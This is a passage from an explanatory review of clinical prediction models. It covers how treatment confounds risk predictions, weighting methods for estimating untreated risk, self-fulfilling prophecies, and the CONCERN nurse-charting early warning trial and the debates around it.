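| Death if nobody received transplants | P(T⁰ ≤ h) | 59–62% |

All four figures are reasonable answers to "What is my risk?" A patient who wants to know what to expect, given the usual chance of a transplant, needs the 43%. A patient deciding whether to accept a transplant needs the last figure and the risk after a transplant. The other three figures hold only while hospitals allocate transplants as they did in the data.

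Developers often don't make clear which treatment their predictions assume. van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five of the models, developers stopped following patients at transplant, which implicitly makes the prediction the risk of death without a transplant, but none of the five studies explained this. Another five studies did not report how they handled transplants.

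Predicting risk under usual care is still useful for some purposes. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that it is an overstatement to say any non-causal prediction model may be futile or harmful. They argue that such models aim to predict a person's probability of an outcome, not to establish what would change it. This is a fair defense of a model that informs patients or helps a ward plan its staffing, but it doesn't cover a model whose low scores lead staff to withhold treatment.

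### Why simple repairs fail

An obvious fix is to make the treatment an input and compare the predictions with and without it. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, tried this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk developed on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, PREDICT gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the drug input to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%.

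Stopping the drugs would not make her safer. People who take them are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and is not among the model's inputs. This is confounding, because that history influences both the treatment and the outcome. Training only on people who do not take the drugs would not help, because the model would again predict about 11%, a figure based on relatively healthy people.

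Other developers train only on people who received the treatment. In a review of prediction models for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, all 58 observational studies included only patients who had received it. Yet the stated main aim of 11 studies was to inform decisions about starting ECMO. The models' predictions may not hold for patients whom physicians judged unsuitable for it.

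Adding inputs can also make a model's results misleading. One analysis of over 17 million British adults seemed to show that smokers were less likely to die of COVID-19. The model included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it may have attributed part of the harm from smoking to the disease. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but policymakers nearly left smokers out of French measures to protect vulnerable people.

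van Geloven and colleagues call these mistakes causal blind spots, and they count ignoring treatment, as in the asthma case, among them. They ask developers to state which treatment decision a model should inform and under what treatment its predictions hold.

### Weighting the untreated patients

Estimating the untreated risk from ordinary records requires three assumptions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. The second is positivity, which means that the records include some untreated patients of every kind for whom the model will make predictions. The third is consistency, which means that the untreated outcomes in the records match what would happen if staff withheld the treatment. In the asthma example, consistency fails if "untreated" patients in the records stayed on an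 ordinary ward but the model's users plan to send such patients home.

Inverse probability weighting uses the untreated patients to stand in for everyone. It weights each one by 1 divided by that patient's probability of remaining untreated. Of the 1,000 patients with asthma in the example, 100 went untreated, so each counts as ten patients. The 20 deaths among them count as 200, so the estimated risk of death without treatment is 20%.

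Weighting untreated patients equally gives the same result as their simple death rate. Equal weights are also wrong if staff chose whom to treat based on something that affects survival, such as blood oxygen level. The next table keeps the totals from the example but divides the patients by oxygen level.

| | Normal oxygen | Low oxygen | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Received intensive care | 420 | 480 | 900 |
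| Untreated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deaths among the untreated | 8 (10%) | 12 (60%) | 20 (20%) |
| Weight of each untreated patient | 6.25 | 25 | |
| Deaths after weighting | 50 | 300 | 350 (35%) |

Staff treated nearly every patient who had low oxygen, so the untreated patients were mostly less ill. Weighting them to match the original mix of patients raises the estimated untreated risk from 20% to 35%.

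A model with oxygen among its inputs could predict 10% for one group and 60% for the other without weighting. Weighting is needed when a variable influenced the treatment but cannot be an input, often because staff measure it only after the model makes its prediction.

### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Prediction models in preventive medicine are often developed from data on people who start treatment during follow-up. QRISK3, a British model, estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and helps physicians decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers excluded people who already took statins, but many others started during the ten years. A person's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar people started taking statins.

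*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) explains why ordinary regression cannot correct for patients starting treatment after a prediction. People who never start statins may have stayed healthier than those who do, so the untreated group is not typical. Adjusting for later cholesterol levels would hide the part of the drug's benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol, and those levels are unknown at the time of prediction.

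A marginal structural model instead uses the later measurements only to calculate weights. For each year, the researchers estimate how likely a person was to receive the treatment they had, first from baseline information and past treatment, then with the later measurements added. The year's weight is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose a man is still not taking statins in year three. If the first estimate of that probability is 90%, and the second is 60% because his cholesterol has risen, his weight for the year is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. He counts for more because the rise in his cholesterol made him less likely to remain untreated.

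Each person's overall weight is the product of their yearly weights. The researchers then fit a model of the outcome to the weighted data, using the baseline inputs and the treatment history. To estimate the untreated risk, they set the treatment to "none" in every year.

Sperrin and colleagues first tried this on simulated patients, half of whom received treatment at each of two points in time. In one setting, the marginal structural model put 29.2% of patients above a treatment threshold of 40%, compared with 14.9% for a model trained only on people untreated at the start and 2.9% for a model that ignored treatment. The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so the results show how large the error can be but not whether the method works on real records.

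They then analyzed the records of 2,974,812 English patients, of whom 5.7% started statins during follow-up. The marginal structural model gave 26.2% of patients a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 10%, compared with 22.6% for the model that ignored later statin use. The difference is about 107,000 patients.

In patients who never took statins, the marginal structural model's predictions matched the observed risk almost exactly, while the other model's were too low. This is weaker evidence than it looks because these patients are not typical. Some never needed the drug, and others had a heart attack before anyone could prescribe it.

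### Checking a prediction nobody can observe

A model's prediction of a patient's risk without treatment is difficult to test because treated patients have no untreated outcome to compare it with. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, cite a review of 13 studies of such models, none of which had assessed performance. Their own method, published in *Epidemiology* in 2024, stops following each patient in the test data when their treatment departs from the stated plan. It then gives more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those no longer followed, and calculates the usual measures of performance on the weighted data.

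In the asthma example, suppose that one model predicts the correct average untreated risk of 35% and another predicts 20%. Of the 100 untreated patients, 20% died, so an unweighted comparison would make the second model look more accurate. With the weights from the table, the observed risk is 35%, which matches the first model's prediction.

In simulations, Keogh and van Geloven's method recovered the true performance when its assumptions held. Testing only on patients who had followed the treatment plan made a correct model of untreated risk look badly calibrated, meaning its predicted risks did not match how often the outcome occurred. When the researchers broke an assumption, their method was also biased, but in 58 of 64 cases the bias was smaller than with that simpler test.

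The researchers also applied the method to 43,190 Americans on the waiting list for a liver transplant. The outcome was death or removal from the list because of worsening health. The average predicted three-year risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and both averages were close to the weighted observations. The c-index, which resembles the AUROC but accounts for when events happen, was 0.749 for the predictions without a transplant and 0.561 for those with one. The model therefore ranked patients fairly well by how urgently they needed a liver, but only slightly better than chance by their risk after receiving one.

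A wrong model can pass this test if the records lack information that both the model and the test need. If nobody had recorded oxygen levels in the asthma example, a developer would wrongly estimate an untreated risk of 20%, and a tester using the same records would calculate weights of ten and also find 20%.

### When a useful model looks wrong

Once staff act on a model's predictions, ordinary tests of its accuracy become harder to interpret. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

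Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of low blood pressure under the care they used to receive. If early treatment halves the risk, 20 of them develop it instead of 40. The model now appears to overestimate the risk twofold, and a more effective treatment would make the apparent error larger. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that successful prognostic models would come to look inaccurate in this way. Sperrin and colleagues argued the same year that preventing this requires explicit causal reasoning.

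Defining the target as the risk without early treatment removes the apparent contradiction, since a predicted risk of 40% can still be correct after staff begin to act. But checking that prediction requires patients with high scores who did not receive early treatment. If staff follow the model, there will soon be almost none, and positivity fails. Logs of staff responses help only partly. If they show that clinicians usually follow the model, a fall in accuracy may mean that treatment is working, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest, or that the model has become worse.

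### When a harmful model looks right

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, then treats only the patients with a good outlook, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

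As an invented example, suppose that 100 patients have each kind of tumor and that all of them used to receive radiotherapy. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 70 survive six months with or without it. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 50 survive with it and 30 without it. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

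van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in this simple setting, where the model has one yes-or-no input and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody.

| Treated under the model | Treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
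| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Their numerical experiments produced harmful models with a stable or rising AUROC even when the treatment's effect was moderate and beneficial on average. In some cases, the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

Calibration is more informative here. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, but only 30% survived after deployment. The researchers proved that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if staff treat each group as before or change treatment only where the change has no effect. A hospital that requires a model meant to improve treatment to stay calibrated will therefore accept only models that do not help.

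These results do not carry over directly to a real hospital, where many inputs matter and staff previously treated some patients in each group. With more inputs, benefits to some patients could offset harm to others with the same score, leaving calibration unchanged. A new drug or a change in the patient population could also alter either measure.

Retraining can reinforce a harmful prediction, as in the simulations by Adam and colleagues. In an example by Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance of survival above 10%. A patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, does not receive ECMO, and dies. The retrained model then predicts 0% for such patients. Improvements in ECMO could have made it worthwhile for them, but the hospital's records would never show this.

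### Unrecorded suspicion and patients who always receive treatment

Predictions under a stated treatment work best when the reasons for treatment are recorded. In acute care, the reason is often a clinician's suspicion. A physician may order antibiotics because a patient looks gray and confused, and the record may contain only the order. If staff treat the patients who look worst, the untreated ones are healthier than their recorded data suggest, and the model underestimates the untreated risk. Conversely, if surgeons choose the fittest dialysis patients for transplants, the patients who don't receive one are sicker than average, and the estimated 59–62% may be too high.

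Tr results can partly solve this problem. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, recommend a method by Xu and colleagues that takes the effect of a treatment from outside sources such as trials. Dividing the observed risk of treated patients by a trial's risk ratio gives the risk they would have had without treatment, so modellers don't need to know why staff treated them. The method assumes that the treatment works as well in these patients as it did in the trial.

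Weighting also becomes unreliable when almost everyone receives the treatment. If staff treated 990 of the 1,000 patients with asthma, each of the ten untreated patients would count for 100. Two deaths among the ten would give an estimated untreated risk of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. One more death would raise the estimate to 30%. If staff treated everyone, the records would contain no information about the untreated risk.

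Sepsis comes close to this extreme because guidelines call for antibiotics soon after recognition. Untreated patients are mostly those whose sepsis nobody suspected, and they may differ from treated patients in many unrecorded ways. A trial cannot supply the missing data because withholding antibiotics would be unethical. Caruana makes the same point about collecting the correct data for asthma. A developer can make a more modest comparison, such as antibiotics now versus in two hours, if physicians' timing varies that much.

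### Care-process features under a counterfactual target

A model that predicts the risk without intensive care could still treat a missing test as a sign of low risk, because changing the target leaves the inputs the same. In the pneumonia data, patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that physicians typically did not order the test for patients who appeared healthy. Sperrin and colleagues list this kind of informative observation among the problems that their method does not solve.

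Weighting can require care-process features. A lactate order may be the best available record of the suspicion that led a physician to give antibiotics, so leaving it out of the weights can worsen confounding. But if nearly everyone with an order also receives antibiotics, including it produces very large weights.

The prediction model does not need to include the variables that control confounding, and van Geloven and colleagues (2025) advise choosing its inputs separately. A developer could use lactate orders to calculate the weights and then train the model on vital signs alone. The resulting score would estimate the average untreated risk of patients with those vital signs, whether or not clinicians have begun to worry about them.

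## Trials and arguments on using clinicians' behavior as an input

Most of the remedies described so far remove clinicians' behavior from a model's inputs or limit its influence. A team led from Columbia University instead built an early warning system mainly from the behavior of registered nurses and tested it in a large randomized trial. The system is called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs).

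### An early warning system built on nurses' charting

Worried nurses check a patient more often and write more in the record. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, describe a version of CONCERN that measures these behaviors. Its inputs include how often nurses recorded each vital sign or added a comment to it, whether they gave an as-needed drug or withheld a scheduled one, and whether their notes mentioned any of 21 topics, such as "general concern". The model uses whether a nurse took the patient's pulse, and whether this was at an unusual hour, but not the pulse rate.

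*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) describes software that uses records of nurses' behavior as an input. For example, a nurse may take vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires them every six, or withhold metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because a patient's pulse is hovering around 60 instead of the usual 90. Every hour, the software converts the last 24 hours of such entries into a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and physicians see when they log in.

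The developers say that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. They found that a red icon was about as strong a sign of an event 48 hours later as a high score on MEWS or NEWS, two standard scores based on vital signs, was of an event 6 hours later. The 42 hours is the difference between those two times, not a measurement of how much earlier alerts came in individual patients. It depends on where each system sets its top category, because a category reserved for very few patients is usually stronger evidence of an event.

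The 42-hour lead is also over other scores, not over the staff. The model relies on nurses charting more once they are concerned, so it cannot detect a problem before those nurses do. The events it predicted also included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care, which worried nurses help to bring about.

### The trial

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report a trial in 74 units of four hospitals in the northeastern United States. They randomly chose 37 units to display the system's icon, while the other 37 gave usual care. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 hospital stays of more than 24 hours. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025.

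| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |

Patients died in 0.55% of stays with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch converts to one death prevented for every 250 patients. The original length-of-stay ratio was 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926), meaning stays were about 9% shorter with CONCERN. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, cite a 2026 author correction that changes the ratio to 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), or about 4% shorter.

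The sepsis result is the least certain. Its interval almost reaches 1, and sepsis was not among the secondary outcomes listed in the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). As with Epic's live alerts, the icon could also change which patients are labeled as having sepsis.

The fall in deaths is large, but the analysis may exaggerate it. Patients moved between units, and the researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient deteriorated on a CONCERN ward and died in a usual-care intensive care unit, the death was counted in the usual-care group. CONCERN wards sent more patients to intensive care, and 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group.

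As a rough estimate, if transferred patients were spread evenly over the 21 units and one in five died there, about 58 deaths of patients from CONCERN wards would be counted in the usual-care group, and about 32 deaths of usual-care patients would be counted in the CONCERN group. Returning these deaths to their original groups would change the death rates to about 0.62% with CONCERN and 0.86% without it, a smaller but still substantial difference. One passage of the paper suggests instead that the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event. In that case, the analysis would omit deaths after a transfer from both groups, with more omitted from the CONCERN group.

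The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the outcome events. If a red icon led physicians to discuss such orders sooner, this exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the CONCERN group than from the other group.

Other trials give little reason to expect an effect this large. Yin and colleagues pooled randomized trials of predictive models outside intensive care, excluding CONCERN, and found an odds ratio for death of 1.22 (interval 0.61 to 2.31). The interval includes a benefit as large as CONCERN's, so the pooled result does not contradict that trial, but it makes a second trial of CONCERN more important.

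### Prediction, communication or attention

Even if CONCERN saved lives, the trial does not show how. The model may have combined many small signs into a better prediction than anyone on the ward had made. Or the nurses may already have known which patients were in trouble, and the physicians learned this from the icon. Staff may also have paid more attention, because CONCERN units received training, posters and pocket cards, as well as an icon that could prompt a second look at the patient list. The usual-care units did not see the icon.

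All three explanations fit the increase in transfers to intensive care. As Yin and colleagues note, more transfers can mean that clinicians recognized deterioration earlier and escalated care appropriately. But transfers alone are unlikely to explain the result. At the usual-care death rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than the 181 it had. The hazard ratio for transfers implies only about 100 extra transfers. Even if each had saved a life, better care on the ward or the way the researchers counted deaths would have to explain the rest of the difference.

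Which explanation is right may not matter to a hospital deciding whether to adopt CONCERN, but it matters to anyone who cites the trial as evidence for using clinicians' behavior as an input, because the trial did not compare that input with another. A new trial could give every unit the same icon and training, but base the icon on nurses' charting in some units, vital signs in others, and a worry rating entered by nurses in the rest. If the worry rating worked as well as charting, the benefit would come mainly from communication. If vital signs worked as well, the nurses' behavior would not be essential.

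### Did nurses change their charting?

The developers expected that nurses might change how they document once a system starts to use their documentation, as Rossetti explains, so their protocol allowed updates to the model during the trial. The team checked performance at the first health system, decided that the model needed no update, and used the same version throughout.

This is indirect evidence that charting did not change drastically, but the supplement reports no charting rates. A model can also keep its accuracy while charting habits change, for example if nurses take more measurements from everyone and the ranking of patients stays the same. The team also dropped a planned comparison with the six months before launch. It could still compare how often nurses took vital signs in the two groups, since the record has timestamps for both.

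Nurses might chart more or less in response to the icon. One who learns that extra entries turn it yellow might add some to get a physician to come, while another might stop writing optional comments because the physician can already see the icon. In the trial, such reactions would be part of CONCERN's effect and would not bias the comparison. They matter more later, because a yellow icon would gradually become less informative if nurses on a busy ward routinely charted more to attract attention.

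### A score that starts with a physician's suspicion

The Sepsis ImmunoScore uses clinicians' behavior in another way: a clinician's order for a blood culture determines which patients get a score. In November 2024, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues described in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* how they developed and tested it on patients who already had such an order. None of its 22 inputs is an order; they are age, vital signs and laboratory results, including two markers of inflammation, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein.

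Every patient has the order, so the model cannot use it to tell them apart. It must rely on the measured values, though it could still learn from whether an optional result, such as lactate, is missing. Bhargava and colleagues also limited that problem by withholding the score when certain key measurements were absent.

In 698 patients from three hospitals that had not supplied training data, the AUROC for sepsis within 24 hours was 0.81 (0.77 to 0.86). Many sepsis models have higher reported AUROCs, but this comparison group was harder because clinicians suspected these patients of having an infection. However, the outcome included patients who already had sepsis when the culture was ordered. For these patients, the model was partly recalculating the definition of sepsis, because several of its inputs, such as platelets and creatinine, are also part of the organ-failure score that defines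 it.

The score sorts patients into four categories. Each category has a likelihood ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of sepsis. About 21.6% of the 698 patients had sepsis, which gives the following risks.

| Category | Likelihood ratio | Approximate risk of sepsis | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 12% | 1.9% |
| High | 2.1 | 37% | 8.7% |
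| Very high | 8.3 | 70% | 18.2% |

These risks still depend on physicians' habits. If physicians began to order cultures more freely, perhaps to obtain a score, and only 10% of the tested patients had sepsis, a "very high" result would mean a risk of about 48% instead of 70%, even with the same likelihood ratio. The study was observational, so it does not show whether patients do better when physicians see the score. The tool also cannot help patients with sepsis if no one orders a culture for them.

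### The case for using clinicians' signals

People who defend these signals point out that nurses notice things that no monitor records. In an example from Rossetti and colleagues' interviews, a nurse may keep raising a patient's supplemental oxygen, which holds the blood oxygen reading at a normal level even as the patient gets worse. Nurses often add a comment to the reading to alert the physician, but clinicians rarely look at such comments. A model that counts them can alert the physician to the problem without requiring the nurse to fill in another form.

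Some statistical evidence supports this. In a model that included CONCERN, MEWS and NEWS, a red CONCERN score was associated with 6.69 times the hazard of deterioration of a green one. The hazard ratios for high MEWS and NEWS scores were only 1.74 and 1.59. Nurses' behavior therefore seems to carry information that these two scores lack, although part of the association must come from nurses' own role in calling the emergency team. Removing the behavior from the inputs would lose this information, and the trial suggests that patients could be worse off.

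This approach is weakest for patients whom nobody watches closely. Nurses with too many patients take fewer measurements, and the model cannot distinguish a calm shift from an overstretched one if both leave the same entries. The developers adjusted the score for demographic biases, which may correct for some differences in how closely nurses watch different groups, but the adjustment cannot replace observations that no nurse made.

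### The case against selling it as early warning

The opposing argument is strongest against the claim that a system can warn staff before they suspect a problem. A hospital that buys a system for this purpose wants help with the patients staff have overlooked. But a score that depends on what staff have already done may reassure them about those same patients. BEACON's low scores after long gaps in lactate testing show how this could happen. A high AUROC makes this worse because it gives staff a reason to trust the low score.

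Physicians may also mistake the score for a second opinion and count their own suspicion twice. On this view, the product can do what its seller claims only if it works on patients for whom no one has yet acted.

The force of this objection depends on whose suspicion counts. On a ward at night, a nurse may have worried for hours before a physician hears of it. Suppose the nurse starts hourly checks at 02:00, the icon turns yellow at 04:00 and the physician orders lactate at 08:00. The warning came two hours after the nurse acted and four hours before the physician did. The objection is sound against a claim that the warning came "before clinicians suspect", which would be false, but it has little force against "before the physician acts", which would be true and useful.

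### The case for judging each use separately

Both arguments may be right about different uses. An input that would invalidate a forecast made at admission may be acceptable in a model that runs after the diagnostic workup. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis and colleagues ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, which roughly means when and how often the model runs, from what point in time it views the outcome, and to which patients and decisions its predictions apply. They give examples of both appropriate and inappropriate leakage from real clinical models.

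Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under stricter conditions. They accept that care-process features support ranking patients by risk, but only within the care processes where the model has been tested. Using the same model before clinicians have recognized the condition requires a new test without those features. If the model mainly helps after recognition, they say, hospitals should use it only then.

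Restricting a score to the stage its developers intended is hard to object to in principle. The main difficulty is practical, because staff may use the score at other stages. A physician may take a green icon as permission to skip a visit, whatever the instructions say. The ImmunoScore study enforced its stage through the culture order and the required measurements, which is more reliable than an instruction. A score displayed beside every patient's name has no similar requirements to limit when staff use it.

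### Four uses compared

The positions are closest on models that rank patients already under investigation, such as the ImmunoScore. No one claims that these models recognize sepsis before the physician does, so the objection to early-warning claims does not apply. But the argument from expert knowledge is also weaker here than it first appears, because every patient has the same culture order. The physician lacks a good way to combine the results. The remaining danger is that staff will treat a low score as proof that a patient is safe, even though about 3% of patients with low scores would have sepsis.

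The best use of signals from clinicians' behavior is probably to alert a distant team. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a program in which nurses at a remote site reviewed the records of high-risk patients and contacted rapid-response teams at the hospitals. A remote nurse cannot see who looks gray or which patient the bedside nurse keeps returning to, so a lactate order gives the remote nurse information that the physician who placed it already has.

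However, a remote team can be misled in the same way as a physician on the ward, and has fewer chances to notice. If a ward is short of nurses, staff record few entries and the patients look stable. A system for remote use should therefore show when staff last examined the patient, and prompt the team to call if the gap is long.

Disagreement is sharpest over early warning systems on the ward. The CONCERN trial is evidence that a system using clinicians' behavior as an input can help, at least where nurses chart thoroughly and physicians see the icon. It does not show that the system detects illness before nurses do. Following Yang and colleagues' approach, developers could report the lead time to each of two proxies for recognition, the nurse's first departure from the usual routine of checks and the physician's first relevant order. For CONCERN, the lead time to the nurse's departure would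 usually be negative, which is acceptable because the system is meant to pass on the nurse's concern.

None of the positions is a good argument for using these inputs to **compare hospitals**. Suppose a model gives patients with a lactate order a 10% risk of death and everyone else 2%. Two hospitals each treat 1,000 similar patients, and 50 die at each. The first orders lactate for 300 patients, so the model predicts 30 + 14 = 44 deaths. The second orders it for 600, so the model predicts 60 + 8 = 68. The first hospital appears to have 14% more deaths than predicted and the second 26% fewer, although their patients are similar and the same number died at each.

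How a hospital comparison should use test orders depends on its purpose. A model for comparing how well hospitals treat similar patients should use only what was true of patients before the hospital could influence the record. If the aim is to compare how quickly hospitals investigate, the orders should be the outcome and not an input. The expert judgment behind orders does not justify using them as an input, because two hospitals may judge patients equally well and differ only in their rules about testing. The objection to early-warning claims does not identify this problem, since a league table is not meant to show how early a model can predict.

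### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over whether CONCERN helps is about whether physicians already know of nurses' worries. If the two talk constantly, the score may only repeat what physicians have already heard. Researchers could test this by asking physicians to estimate each patient's risk before they see the icon, then checking whether the icon improves on the estimate. The answer may well differ between a small intensive care unit and a large ward at night.

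People also disagree about what happens to patients with low scores. The CONCERN developers set their thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, which leaves about three-quarters green. Deaths fell overall, so any harm to green patients was smaller than the benefit to the rest, but the overall result doesn't rule out such harm. The team could test for it by calculating scores for the usual-care patients from their records and comparing green patients in the two groups. The fear of false reassurance would be justified if green patients on CONCERN units received fewer checks or died more often. Otherwise, it would be hard to argue that the system leads clinicians to neglect patients whom nobody has noticed.

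It is also unclear how well a model based on nurses' habits would work in other hospitals. Both health systems in the trial were urban and in the same region, and Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that nursing practice may differ elsewhere, especially in other countries. If a hospital required vital signs every two hours for everyone, the model would lose one of its clearest signals. Running the model there without displaying its score could show whether it still identifies patients who deteriorate, but only a trial there could show whether displaying the score saves lives.
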